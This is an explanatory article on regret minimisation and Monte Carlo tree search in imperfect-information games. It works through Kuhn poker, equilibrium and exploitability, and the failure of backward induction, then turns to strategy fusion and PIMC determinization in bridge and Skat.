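# Regret minimisation in imperfect-information games, and why standard Monte Carlo tree search fails there

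## Games with hidden information, equilibrium play and Monte Carlo tree search

In a game of imperfect information, at least one player has to act without knowing everything that has happened so far. Poker is the usual example, since nobody sees the other players' cards. Chess and Go are games of perfect information because both players see the whole board. Auctions and security patrols also involve hidden information, since bidders do not know what their rivals will pay and a patrol does not know where the intruder is. Lisý (2014), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Imperfect-Information Games*, mentions airport security patrols and coast guards that were already using computed game strategies every day.

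Programs for perfect-information games mostly look ahead from the current position, and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is one of the most successful ways of doing so. When information is hidden, standard MCTS is not guaranteed to find good play. The methods that have such a guarantee come largely from regret minimisation, a family of learning rules that shift play towards the actions that would have done better in the past. Comparing the two approaches requires a common description of a game and a measure of how good a strategy is.

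### The game as a tree

An extensive-form game is represented as a tree. Each inner node belongs to a player or to chance, the branches leaving it are the available actions, and each leaf holds a payoff for every player. Chance events, such as a shuffle or a dice roll, follow fixed probabilities that every player knows. A history is the exact sequence of moves from the root, including hidden moves, so each history corresponds to a single node.

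Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to work through by hand. The deck has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card, and the third card stays face down. Player one either checks or bets one more chip. After a bet, player two calls or folds. After a check, player two can also check, in which case the higher card wins the two chips, or bet, in which case player one calls or folds. There are six possible deals and five ways the betting can go, so the game tree has thirty leaves.

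Suppose player one in Kuhn poker holds the queen, checks, and faces a bet. Player two has either the jack or the king, and player one cannot tell which. These two possible histories form an information set, which is a group of histories that the player to move cannot tell apart, so player one must follow the same strategy in both. Each player has six information sets. Player one may have to act with any of three cards at the start and again after a check and a bet, and player two may have to act with any of three cards after a check or after a bet.

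A behavioural strategy gives a probability for each action at each information set. For player one in Kuhn poker, this takes six numbers. Alternatively, the player could choose at random among 64 complete plans for the game before the deal. The behavioural form is far more compact, and Kuhn proved in 1953 that it can reproduce the outcome probabilities of any such random choice if players have perfect recall, meaning that they never forget what they knew or did earlier. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013) gives the exact condition, which is that any two histories in one of a player's information sets must contain the same sequence of that player's own earlier information sets and actions. A bridge partnership treated as a single player violates this condition because the player knows one hand at one turn and no longer knows it at the next.

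Real games have the same elements but are much larger. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, puts the number of information sets at about 3 × 10¹⁴ for two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, and at 6 × 10¹⁶¹ for the no-limit version played at the Annual Computer Poker Competition. A table of probabilities for the no-limit version would be too large to store.

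### Why a predictable strategy loses

Rock-paper-scissors fits the same framework if player one chooses first, in secret, and the three resulting histories form one information set for player two. One player wins whatever the other loses, so the game is zero-sum and $u_1 = -u_2$, where $u_i(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff when the players use strategies $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$.

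A best response to a strategy is one that wins the most against it on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a player who always chooses rock is paper, which makes the rock player lose 1 every round. Always choosing paper or scissors is just as bad. Even a mild bias can be exploited: against 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, paper wins four rounds in ten and loses three, for an average gain of 0.1 per round. The opponent can gain on average unless the player chooses each move with probability one third, which raises the player's worst-case average payoff to 0. Chess and Go always have an optimal strategy that involves no randomness, whereas every deterministic strategy in rock-paper-scissors loses to some opponent.

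A pair of strategies $(\sigma_1^*, \sigma_2^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium when neither player gains by deviating alone, that is, when for each player $i$ and every alternative strategy $\sigma_i$

$$u_i(\sigma_i^*, \sigma_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}^*),$$

where $-i$ stands for the opponent. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem: in a finite two-player zero-sum game, the most that player one can guarantee is equal to the least that player two can hold player one to,

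$$\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2) = \min_{\sigma_2}\max_{\sigma_1} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

This common number is the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least this value on average against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy in advance. Schmid notes that someone who plays an equilibrium strategy and alternates seats therefore cannot lose on average. The guarantee does not hold for games with more than two players or payoffs that do not sum to a constant.

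Kuhn poker is worth −1/18 of a chip per hand to player one, who has the disadvantage of acting first. Player one has infinitely many equilibrium strategies, but player two has only one. In that strategy, player two always bets or calls with the king. With the queen, they never bet, and they call a bet one time in three. With the jack, they fold to any bet and bluff one time in three after a check.

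### Measuring how far a strategy is from equilibrium

Exploitability is the amount a strategy loses, compared with equilibrium play, against an opponent who best responds to it. With $v_i$ for the value of the game to player $i$ and $BR(\sigma_i)$ for a best response to $\sigma_i$, the formula is

$$\text{expl}(\sigma_i) = v_i - u_i(\sigma_i, BR(\sigma_i)).$$

It is zero for an equilibrium strategy and positive for anything else.

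If player two follows the equilibrium except that they never bluff with the jack, they bet after a check only when they hold the king. Player one's best response with the queen is therefore to check and to fold to any bet, which wins one chip from the jack and loses one to the king, for an average of 0. With the jack, player one loses the one-chip ante. With the king, player one bets, the jack folds and the queen calls a third of the time, for an average gain of 7/6. The average over the three cards is (−1 + 0 + 7/6)/3 = 1/18. Player two's expected result falls from +1/18 to −1/18, so the exploitability of never bluffing is 1/9 of a chip per hand. The whole difference comes from player one's hands with the queen, which would lose a third of a chip on average against the equilibrium strategy.

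The same calculation works in general. Once one player's strategy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary single-player decision problem. The procedure Schmid describes first goes down the tree, working out how likely each history in an information set is, given chance and the fixed player's earlier moves. This is the step that uses the fact that "a bet means the king". The procedure then goes back up from the leaves and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff at each information set, so the resulting strategy doesn't need any randomisation.

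Published exploitability figures use different conventions. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) defines exploitability for one player's strategy, as above. Schmid averages the two players' losses, while Lisý (2014), in *Alternative Selection Functions for Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search*, reports their sum. Comparing algorithms without accounting for this difference can introduce an error of a factor of two.

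Exploitability is also a blunt, worst-case measure. Schmid points out that a strong chess program with one losing line that a clever opponent could find has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns.

### How Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move

Rémi Coulom and, separately, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed MCTS in 2006. According to Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, it raised Go programs from 14 kyu, an average amateur level, to 5 dan, an advanced one, and AlphaGo was later built on MCTS combined with neural networks. Basic MCTS needs only the rules of the game.

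The program stores part of the game tree, starting with only the current position, and repeats four steps until its time runs out. In selection, it walks down the stored tree from the root, choosing a move at each node by a rule that depends on earlier results. In expansion, it reaches the edge of the stored tree and normally adds one node. In simulation, it plays on from there to the end of the game, using random moves in the simplest version. In backup, it updates the visit count and average result of every node on the path from the new node to the root. When time is up, the program plays the move at the root with the best average.

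Most of the skill lies in selection. A move that has done well so far deserves more attention, but a move that has done badly in three trials may only have been unlucky. The standard rule, UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), treats each node as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, known as a multi-armed bandit problem. After trying each move once, it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

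$$\bar{x}_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar{x}_a$ is the average result of move $a$ so far, $n$ the number of visits to the node and $n_a$ the number of times the program has tried $a$ there. The second term is an exploration bonus. It shrinks as a move accumulates trials and creeps up while the program neglects it. Świechowski and colleagues give √2 as the usual first setting for $C$ when results lie between 0 and 1.

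Suppose a node has 100 visits, 70 for a move averaging 0.60 and 30 for a move averaging 0.50. With $C = \sqrt{2}$ the scores are about 0.96 and 1.05, so the program next tries the move with the lower average. At the opponent's nodes it applies the same rule with the sign of the results reversed, since the opponent wants to minimise the searching player's payoff.

### Why the search converges in chess and Go

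In a perfect-information game, every position is a complete game of its own, because the best move depends only on what can still happen, not on how the players reached the position. An algorithm can therefore find optimal play by working upwards from the leaves of the game tree. It solves the last decisions, replaces each with its value, then solves the decisions just above them.

UCT reaches the same answer by sampling. At the lowest decision nodes, the payoffs from each move are stable, so the rule soon chooses the best move on nearly all visits, and the node's average approaches that move's value. One level up, the payoffs drift at first because the choices at the nodes below are still changing. The payoffs settle as those choices do, and the same argument applies at each level up to the root. The exploration bonus ensures that every move continues to be tried, but the share of visits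 that goes to inferior moves tends to zero.

Kocsis and Szepesvári used this induction to prove that with UCT, the probability of choosing the wrong move at the root goes to zero as the number of simulations grows. Their theorem covers problems with a single decision-maker. For two players, they ran experiments on random game trees in which the sum of hidden move values decides the winner. In trees with two moves per position and depth 20, and in trees with eight moves and depth 8, UCT converged to the correct move after roughly as many leaf evaluations as alpha-beta search, the classical method that skips branches that cannot affect the outcome. Sampling moves uniformly left a substantial error rate however long it ran.

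The 2006 proof has a gap. It requires the average result at a node to settle around its mean exponentially fast, but the step meant to establish this wrongly assumes that the samples are independent, when each choice inside the tree depends on earlier results. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, identified the problem and proved convergence for a close variant of the textbook formula, whose bonus grows in proportion to $n^{1/4}/n_a^{1/2}$ instead of with the logarithm. AlphaGo Zero had used a similar polynomial bonus, $n^{1/2}/n_a$. Later work, which *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) reviews, extended the result from deterministic problems to ones with random outcomes.

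Convergence can still be extremely slow. Lisý cites a result by Coquelin and Munos that in a badly shaped tree of depth $D$, the total loss from UCT's inferior choices can be as large as a tower of $D-1$ nested exponentials. But with perfect information, UCT eventually finds the right move if given enough computing time.

### What a solution has to deliver

None of this reasoning carries over automatically to a player who holds a queen and faces a bet, because the value of a call depends on how often the opponent would have bet a jack. The aim also changes, since there may be no single best move and a program must produce a set of probabilities with low exploitability. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) calls a strategy ε-safe when its exploitability is at most a chosen threshold ε.

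Match results do not settle whether a player has such a strategy. If the player two who never bluffs faces a player one who follows any of the equilibrium strategies, player one still loses 1/18 of a chip per hand, the same as against perfect play. Not bluffing saves player two chips when player one holds the king, but loses the same amount on average when player one holds the queen, even though player one's calls with the queen now meet only kings. Even a million hands against this opponent would not reveal that player two's strategy gives away 1/9 of a chip per hand to anyone who adapts to it.

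An exact best response reveals the flaw, but computing one requires traversing the whole game tree, which is infeasible in the largest games. One can instead train a program to beat the fixed strategy, and whatever it wins above the value of the game is a lower bound on the exploitability. If the program wins no more than that value, the strategy may be sound, or the program may be too weak to exploit it. Confirming that exploitability is low requires either the full best-response calculation or a method with a proven upper bound.

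## Why a position with hidden information has no value of its own

Backward induction starts at the last decisions of a game, which lead directly to payoffs. In Kuhn poker, one such decision comes when player one holds the queen, has checked and now faces a bet. Folding loses the one-chip ante. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king. A program cannot calculate the value of calling from these payoffs alone, whereas a chess decision this close to the end would be trivial.

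Let β be the probability that player two bets with the jack after a check, and suppose player two always bets with the king. The jack and the king were equally likely before the bet, so the chance of facing the jack is now β/(1 + β), and a call is worth on average

$$2\cdot\frac{\beta}{1+\beta} - 2\cdot\frac{1}{1+\beta} = -\frac{2(1-\beta)}{1+\beta}.$$

If player two never bluffs, calling loses 2 chips. If player two always bluffs, calling breaks even on average. If player two bluffs with probability β = 1/3, calling loses 1 chip on average, the same as folding. The payoffs in the game tree below the decision are identical in all three cases.

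### Where working backwards fails

Player two chooses β with player one's reply in mind. Checking with the jack always loses one chip, so a bluff is worthwhile only if player one folds often enough. If player one checks every hand at the start and always calls with the king, bluffing is better than checking when player one calls with the queen less than one time in three. The value of a call therefore depends on how often player two bluffs, which depends on how often player one calls. An equilibrium exists, with both frequencies at one third, but finding it requires solving for the two together, so a calculation that starts at the leaves cannot work out either one first.

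Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) state in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the value of a decision depends on what the players do afterwards, and also on what they did, and would have done in other circumstances, before and at the time of the decision. Tracking beliefs about the opponent doesn't remove this dependence. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a player who wants to predict the opponent needs a belief about what the opponent has seen, that the opponent's belief about the player's own information also matters, and that this hierarchy of beliefs has no natural end.

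The difficulty also arises when the players share a goal. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call it the backward dependence problem and illustrate it with two partners who win if they choose the same side of a coin. The second partner doesn't see the first one's choice. If the first chooses heads with probability $p$, the second's best reply wins with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$, so the second partner's decision has no defined value unless $p$ is specified.

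This makes games with hidden information harder to solve in practice. By 2007 researchers had solved checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ states, by splitting it into parts they could solve separately. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has only 9 × 10¹⁷ states, yet it was still unsolved when *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* appeared, because the best algorithms of the time had to store the complete strategy.

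### A payoff that play can no longer reach

Supplying the missing beliefs does not repair tree search. A game small enough to solve in a few lines shows why. It comes from *Online Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Lisý, Lanctot and Bowling, 2015).

Chance picks branch A or branch B with equal probability. The first player goes left or right without knowing which branch was picked. In branch A the game then ends. In branch B the second player, who has not seen the first player's move, also goes left or right. The second player pays the first player the following amounts.

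| | First player goes left | First player goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Branch A: the game ends | 1 | 0 |
| Branch B: second player goes left | 3 | 0 |
| Branch B: second player goes right | 0 | 3 |

In branch B the second player wants to go the opposite way from the first. Let $q$ be the probability that the second player goes left. The first player's two moves then earn

$$\text{left: } \tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac12\cdot 3q = \tfrac12 + \tfrac32 q, \qquad \text{right: } \tfrac12\cdot 0 + \tfrac12\cdot 3(1-q) = \tfrac32 - \tfrac32 q.$$

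If the second player mixes evenly, left earns the first player 1.25 and right earns 0.75, so the first player always goes left. The second player can reduce the 1.25 by going right more often, until both moves earn the first player the same amount. If $q$ is the probability that the second player goes left, this happens when ½ + (3/2)$q$ = 3/2 − (3/2)$q$, which gives $q$ = 1/3. Both moves then earn the first player 1. Any other $q$ makes one of them earn more than 1, so the second player's equilibrium strategy is to go left one time in three.

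The first player must leave the second with no profitable reply. If the first player goes left with probability $p$, then in branch B the second player loses $3p$ on average by going left and $3(1-p)$ by going right. The two losses are equal at $p = 1/2$, so the first player goes left and right equally often, and the value of the game is 1.

Now raise the payoff of 1 in branch A to 2. Nothing in branch B changes, and the second player only ever acts in branch B, when the payoff in branch A is already out of reach. But the first player's move to the left now earns 1 + (3/2)$q$. Setting this equal to 3/2 − (3/2)$q$ gives $q$ = 1/6. The second player should now go left only one time in six. For any payoff $x$ between 0 and 3 in that corner of the table, the same calculation gives

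$$q = \frac12 - \frac{x}{6}.$$

A larger prize in branch A makes the first player more inclined to choose left in branch B too, because the first player can't tell the branches apart. To compensate, the second player has to make left less rewarding in branch B.

Correct play therefore depends on parts of the game that the players can no longer reach. This is called non-locality, and it affects the values of individual nodes too. The node where the first player has gone left in branch B is worth $3q$ to the first player, which is 1 in the original game and 0.5 in the altered one, although the tree below it is the same in both.

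The unreachable part can also be an option that the opponent turned down. In Coin Toss, the running example of *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, player one sees how a fair coin has landed and either sells it or plays on. If player one plays on, player two guesses the side, and player one loses \$1 if the guess is right and wins \$1 if it is wrong. Selling earns player one \$0.50 with heads and loses \$0.50 with tails. Player two's best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time, because playing on then earns player one the same on average as selling, whichever side landed. If the two sale prices were swapped, player two should guess heads three quarters of the time, so player two has to know the prices even though player two only guesses when there has been no sale.

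### Why a correct belief is not enough

When the second player moves in the game of Lisý and colleagues, the correct belief is that the first player went left with probability 1/2. Given that belief, the second player's expected loss is 3/2 for going left, going right, or any mixture of the two. A search that looks only at branch B therefore cannot distinguish between these replies. If it samples both possibilities equally often, it is likely to recommend an even mix.

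The replies look equally good, but they are not equally safe against a first player who adapts. Relative to the value of the game, the second player loses 0.25 by mixing evenly, 0.5 by always going right, and 1 by always going left. A better rule for breaking ties would not solve the problem in general. If the payoff in branch A changes from 1 to 2, the correct belief remains one half, but the correct probability of going left falls from 1/3 to 1/6. A procedure that receives only the belief and the tree below it gets the same inputs in both games, so it must be wrong in at least one.

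Such ties are typical of equilibrium play. If the first player favoured left, the second player would have a clear best reply and the first player would do worse, so good play tends to produce beliefs that leave the opponent indifferent. The second player has to use particular probabilities because the first player would switch moves if those probabilities were different, and a search that treats the first player's move as settled leaves out that response.

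A version of Matching Pennies in Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, has the same problem without any unreachable branch. Player two secretly chooses heads or tails, and player one then tries to match. A match on heads gives player one 1, a match on tails gives 2, and a mismatch gives 0. If player two chooses heads with probability $p$, player one earns $p$ by answering heads and $2(1-p)$ by answering tails. Player two's equilibrium strategy is $p = 2/3$, which makes these equal. Every reply by player one then earns 2/3.

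All of those replies are best responses to the correct belief, but only one is safe. Suppose player one answers heads with probability $r$. Player two can limit player one's expected payoff to $r$ by always choosing heads, or to $2(1-r)$ by always choosing tails. Player one can guarantee only the smaller of these, which is largest at $r = 2/3$, where both equal $2/3$. At $r = 1/2$ the guarantee falls to $1/2$, and at $r = 1$ or $r = 0$ it falls to zero, because player two can always choose the other side.

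When a belief is slightly wrong, the best reply becomes more definite but no safer. If player one puts the chance of heads at 0.67, the best reply is always heads, and at 0.66 it is always tails. The opponent can exploit either reply for the full 2/3. In Coin Toss, suppose player two believes that player one plays on three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. On that belief, the coin shows heads 60% of the times player two has to guess, so the best reply is to guess heads every time. If player one expects this, they can sell with heads and play on with tails, earning an average of \$0.75 per game even though the game's value is zero.

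The player who moves first has a similar problem. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors with the stakes doubled whenever either player chooses scissors. In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, and each of the first player's moves leads to a position worth 0. A program that looks one move ahead, as a chess program would, and uses these equilibrium values finds that all three moves are worth 0, so it cannot work out how often to play each one. The values are 0 only while the opponent keeps to the equilibrium mix. If the first player always chose rock, the opponent would switch to paper and rock would be worth −1. In chess, by contrast, the value of a move does not depend on how often a player chooses it.

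### What beliefs can and cannot restore

Describing the position more fully recovers part of what is lost. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a public belief state, which combines everything the players have openly observed with probabilities for what each privately knows. In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a unique value. In branch B, if the first player is equally likely to have gone left or right, that value is 3/2 to the first player. The separate values of having gone left and having gone right are still not determined. Left is worth $3q$ and right is worth $3(1-q)$. Every $q$ is optimal at this belief, so each can be worth anything from 0 to 3.

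Sources disagree on whether the strategies also carry over. A game with hidden information can be turned into one without it if the players announce their strategies as they go, so that everyone can update the same public beliefs. Garrido-Merchán states that an equilibrium of this announced game yields an equilibrium of the original. Sokota and colleagues proved in 2023 that it can instead yield a maximally exploitable strategy. The proof is the stronger evidence, and Matching Pennies shows how this happens. If player two has announced a two-thirds chance of heads, player one can play heads every time and lose nothing, because player two cannot take the announcement back. In the original game, player two announces nothing and is free to choose tails.

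The same paper also shows that the strategies do carry over if the players' objectives are altered so that every subgame has a single equilibrium. A small reward for randomness achieves this. In the game with branches A and B, suppose we add to each player's payoff 0.1 times the entropy of their own move probabilities, a standard measure of randomness, and subtract the same bonus for the opponent. In the original version, the first player then goes left about 51.1% of the time, and the second player's only best reply is to go left about 33.5% of the time. With the payoff of 2 in branch A, the figures are about 52.6% and 17%. The beliefs in the two versions now differ slightly, which is enough to determine the reply. The drawback is that the result is an equilibrium of a slightly different game, although a smaller bonus brings it as close as desired to an equilibrium of the original.

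### Acting alike, randomising and looking elsewhere

Frank and Basin (1996), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, examined bridge programs that sample possible deals of the hidden cards and solve each one. They argued that this method must lead to suboptimal play, even with a statistically significant sample, because of two problems now usually called strategy fusion and non-locality. The need to randomise is separate from both, and a method can handle any one of the three while failing to handle the others.

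A player must use the same strategy in situations they cannot tell apart. Strategy fusion is the error of planning as if the player could use a different strategy in each. This requirement applies even without an opponent. For example, someone looking for an object in one of two closed rooms cannot plan to open the left door if the object is on the left and the right door if it is on the right.

A player who acts the same way in positions they cannot tell apart can still be predictable, like one who always chooses rock. A player can also be unpredictable but use the wrong probabilities, as the second player does when mixing evenly in branch B. That player has only one information set, so there is nothing to fuse, and an even mix is as random as a choice between two moves can be. The missing 0.25 comes entirely from ignoring branch A.

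Some authors use "non-locality" for a milder problem. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) uses it to mean that the likely values of hidden information depend on earlier moves, and lists methods that address this by sampling the likelier possibilities more often. Better sampling helps a program that would otherwise treat every hand as equally likely after a large bet, but it doesn't help the second player in branch B, whose belief is already correct.

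### When the hidden state does not adapt

Hidden information is much easier to deal with when there is no opponent. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one decision-maker receives imperfect observations of a state that changes according to fixed probabilities. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in the left or the right room, and a sensor names the correct room 85% of the time. After one reading of "left", the probability that the object is there is 0.85. After two, it is 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. This probability, called the belief, is all the decision-maker needs from the history of readings to make the next decision. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) calls the belief a lossless summary, meaning that an agent who acts on it can do as well as one who remembers everything.

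Garrido-Merchán credits the result behind this to Karl Johan Åström, who showed in 1965 that the best achievable value depends on the history only through the belief. Each belief can therefore be treated like a position in chess, with a value that follows from what can still happen. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so exact calculation is often infeasible, but the method of working backwards still applies.

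Tree search also works here. POMCP, an extension of MCTS that David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010, keeps one node for each sequence of actions and observations. As *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) describes it, each simulation draws a possible state from the initial belief, chooses actions by the UCT rule and samples the resulting states and observations from a model of the environment. Because the nodes record only what the agent has done and seen, the agent acts the same way in situations it cannot distinguish. According to *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018), the method converges to a value function within any chosen margin ε of the optimum.

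If a fair coin replaces the first player in the game of Lisý and colleagues, the second player's belief in branch B is still one half each way, and every reply still has the same expected loss. The second player can now go left every time and lose 1 per game on average, the same as with any other strategy, because the coin won't start landing on "left" more often in response. Against a real opponent, a second player who always went left would lose up to 2 per game. Changing the payoff in branch A changes how much the second player loses against the coin, but not what they should do.

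Partners with shared interests fall in between. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two rescuers each receive a private signal, correct 80% of the time, about which of two doors hides a victim. They score 10 if both choose the right door and −10 if both choose the wrong one. If the penalty for choosing different doors is 2 points, their best plan is for each to follow their own signal, for an average score of 5.36. If the penalty is 20, following the signals averages −0.4, and they do better to ignore them and agree on a door in advance, which averages 0. In both cases, a rescuer whose signal points left is 80% sure that the victim is on the left, so choosing well also requires knowing the partner's plan. But once the rescuer knows that plan, any best reply to it will do, since the partner has no wish to exploit the choice.

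An opponent whose strategy never changes is effectively part of the environment. A program that searches over beliefs is therefore well suited to finding weaknesses in a fixed poker strategy, but it can't be relied on to produce a strategy that has none.

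## What happens when tree search is run on these games anyway

Programs for bridge, poker and blind versions of board games use tree search despite these problems, and some play very well. They adapt it in two main ways. In determinization, the program guesses the hidden information and searches as if everyone could see it, while in information-set search it builds a single tree around what each player knows. Determinization can misjudge a position no matter how long the search runs. Information-set search avoids that error, but with UCT its strategies can get worse as the search runs longer.

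### Guessing the hidden cards

The most common form of determinization is perfect information Monte Carlo (PIMC). On its turn, the program deals the unseen cards at random, consistent with what it has observed, and estimates how each legal move would turn out if all the cards were face up. It repeats this for many deals and plays the move with the best average result. The program treats each deal as a perfect-information game, so it can use alpha-beta search or other methods that work in chess.

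*Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010) gives a small example of how this goes wrong. The player to move doesn't know which of two possible deals is the real one. Going right wins 1 in both deals. Going left leads to a second choice, between *a* and *b*, where the winning option depends on the deal.

| | Deal 1 | Deal 2 |
|---|---|---|
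| Right | 1 | 1 |
| Left, then *a* | 1 | −1 |
| Left, then *b* | −1 | 1 |

With the cards face up, a player who goes left picks *a* in deal 1 and *b* in deal 2 and wins 1 both times. PIMC therefore scores left and right equally and may choose either. But a real player who goes left doesn't know the deal and has to guess, so left is worth 0 if the deals are equally likely. This error, called strategy fusion, comes from combining two plans that no player could follow at once.

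More samples don't help, because left scores exactly 1 in every deal and so averages 1 however many deals are sampled. Frank and Basin identified this error in bridge programs. If going right scored 0.9 instead of 1, PIMC would go left every time and score 0.9 less per game on average than it would by going right.

Strategy fusion doesn't always lead to a bad move. If going right lost 1, PIMC would correctly go left, although it would overestimate the result. Long and colleagues point out that a mistake requires both a later choice whose best option depends on the deal and a better alternative elsewhere.

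The error can also make a program too pessimistic, because the search lets the opponent see everything as well. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024), in *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, modify rock-paper-scissors so that the first player can either leave and lose 0.6 or choose a move in secret and play as usual. Playing is worth 0 in equilibrium. In the open version of the game, the second player sees the move and beats it, so the search values playing at −1 and the program leaves. More samples would not help, because the first player has no hidden information to guess.

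Because every player has full information in the sampled games, the search also assigns no value to gaining or concealing information. In Kuhn poker, this produces a player who never bluffs and calls too often. When player two holds the jack after a check, an opponent who could see the jack would call any bet, so betting loses 2 and checking loses 1, and the program always checks. When player two holds the queen and faces a bet, the opponent has a jack in half of the sampled deals and a king in the rest, so calling averages 0 while folding loses 1, and the program always calls. In equilibrium, player two would bluff with the jack and call with the queen one time in three each.

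Player one can exploit this by betting only with the king, checking everything else and folding to any bet. This earns player one 1/6 of a chip per hand. Long and colleagues measured the same loss, about 0.166, when PIMC played as player two against a best response. The program's exploitability is therefore 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9, half from never bluffing and half from always calling. Against an equilibrium opponent, the program won 1/18 of a chip per hand, which is the game's full value for player two.

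### Why guessing works in bridge and Skat

In their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig call this method "averaging over clairvoyancy" and say it can recommend something that "no sane person" would do. Yet it produced the first strong bridge programs. Matthew Ginsberg described the programs available before 1994 as "hopelessly weak". His program, GIB, appeared in 1998 and was the first full-featured bridge player to use PIMC. By 2001 it was arguably the best bridge program in the world, with about the strength of a human expert. According to Long and colleagues, most of this strength came from PIMC, although Ginsberg added other techniques to correct some of its errors.

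*Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) reports that sampling deals solved only 66% of a set of bridge problems from an expert text. The paper's own algorithm, payoff-reduction minimaxing, solved over 95% and exposed five errors in the text. Textbook problems tend to feature positions where the obvious play is wrong, so the 66% probably understates how well sampling does on ordinary hands. Still, the results show that strategy fusion matters in bridge and that a better algorithm can avoid many of the resulting mistakes.

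To find out which games suit PIMC, Long and colleagues generated artificial ones. Each was a two-player game eight moves deep, with two options per move and a win or loss at the end. Each player had eight possible private situations, giving 64 possible deals. The games varied in three properties:

- **Leaf correlation** is the probability that the last decision makes no difference, because both options lead to the same result.
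- **Bias** is the probability that such a settled ending favours one particular player.
- **The disambiguation factor** describes how quickly play reveals the hidden information. At 0 it reveals nothing directly, and at 1 it reveals everything at once.

For every combination of settings, they generated 10,000 trees and played two games on each, with the players swapping seats. The opponent used an equilibrium strategy computed with counterfactual regret minimisation. They also tested a player who moved at random.

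PIMC did worst when leaf correlation was low, both in absolute terms and relative to random play. If the last move can still decide the game, a search with all the cards revealed finds a win at the end of almost every line, so earlier moves appear not to matter, although they often do in the real game. Bias had a smaller effect, and lopsided games were somewhat easier for PIMC.

PIMC lost most to the equilibrium player at intermediate values of the disambiguation factor. When the factor was low and play revealed very little, PIMC lost less, but so did the random player, because luck decided many of the games. PIMC's advantage over random play grew as the factor rose. Near 1, where the game almost has perfect information, PIMC played close to optimally.

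The researchers then measured the same properties in real games. Skat is a German card game in which one player competes against two others. In Skat and Hearts, leaf correlation ranged from 0.8 to nearly 1, and the disambiguation factor was about 0.6 because every trick reveals cards. In artificial games with similar values, PIMC lost only about 0.1 per game to the equilibrium player, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1, and did about 0.4 better than random play. Kuhn poker has a leaf correlation of 0.5 and a disambiguation factor of 0, values at which PIMC gains little over random play.

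A more direct test used Skat endgames. About 15% of games were still undecided with three tricks to go, when the rest of the game was small enough to solve. Across 3,000 such endgames, PIMC lost 0.42 tournament points per deal compared with the computed solution. Averaged over all deals, the loss is 0.063 points. A PIMC player would therefore lose about 11 points in a tournament series of 180 deals, while luck and other factors produce a standard deviation of 778.

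This is good evidence that the method is adequate for the end of a Skat game. It doesn't cover mistakes made before the last three tricks, and the benchmark may be imperfect because counterfactual regret minimisation isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium with three players. The artificial games also tested PIMC only against an equilibrium player, who doesn't adapt. Kuhn poker shows how misleading such a test can be, and Long and colleagues list exploitability as an open issue.

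Solving these card games completely was not a realistic alternative. A bridge player can receive about 6.35 × 10¹¹ different hands, which is close to the total number of states in the largest poker games solved by 2010. That figure excludes the other players' hands and the play. For Skat, the researchers estimated more than 10¹⁴ information sets even for a single deal seen from one player's side.

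### Sharing one tree

Strategy fusion occurs because the search makes a separate decision for each deal. One remedy is to make one decision per information set for the first few moves, and to assume that all cards are visible only after that. Arjonilla and colleagues do this in Extended PIMC, which samples deals, plays random moves to a fixed depth, and estimates the results from there with an evaluator that assumes all cards are visible. It combines these samples into a small game with hidden information, then solves that game with an algorithm that makes one decision per information set. At depth 1, the method is ordinary PIMC. Arjonilla and colleagues proved that greater depth never increases the number of information sets with strategy fusion, and that the number falls to zero once the depth reaches the end of the game.

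The benefit depended heavily on the game. In Dark Chess, players see only the enemy pieces they could capture. On a 4×4 board, against PIMC with a fixed one-second budget, Extended PIMC with a 100-second budget won about 45% of games at depth 1, 65% at depth 2 and 80% at depth 3. In Battleship and a simple trick-taking game, extra depth made no difference. Players of those games observe mostly the same events, whereas much of what a player learns in Dark Chess is private, so the opponent has many more possibilities to consider.

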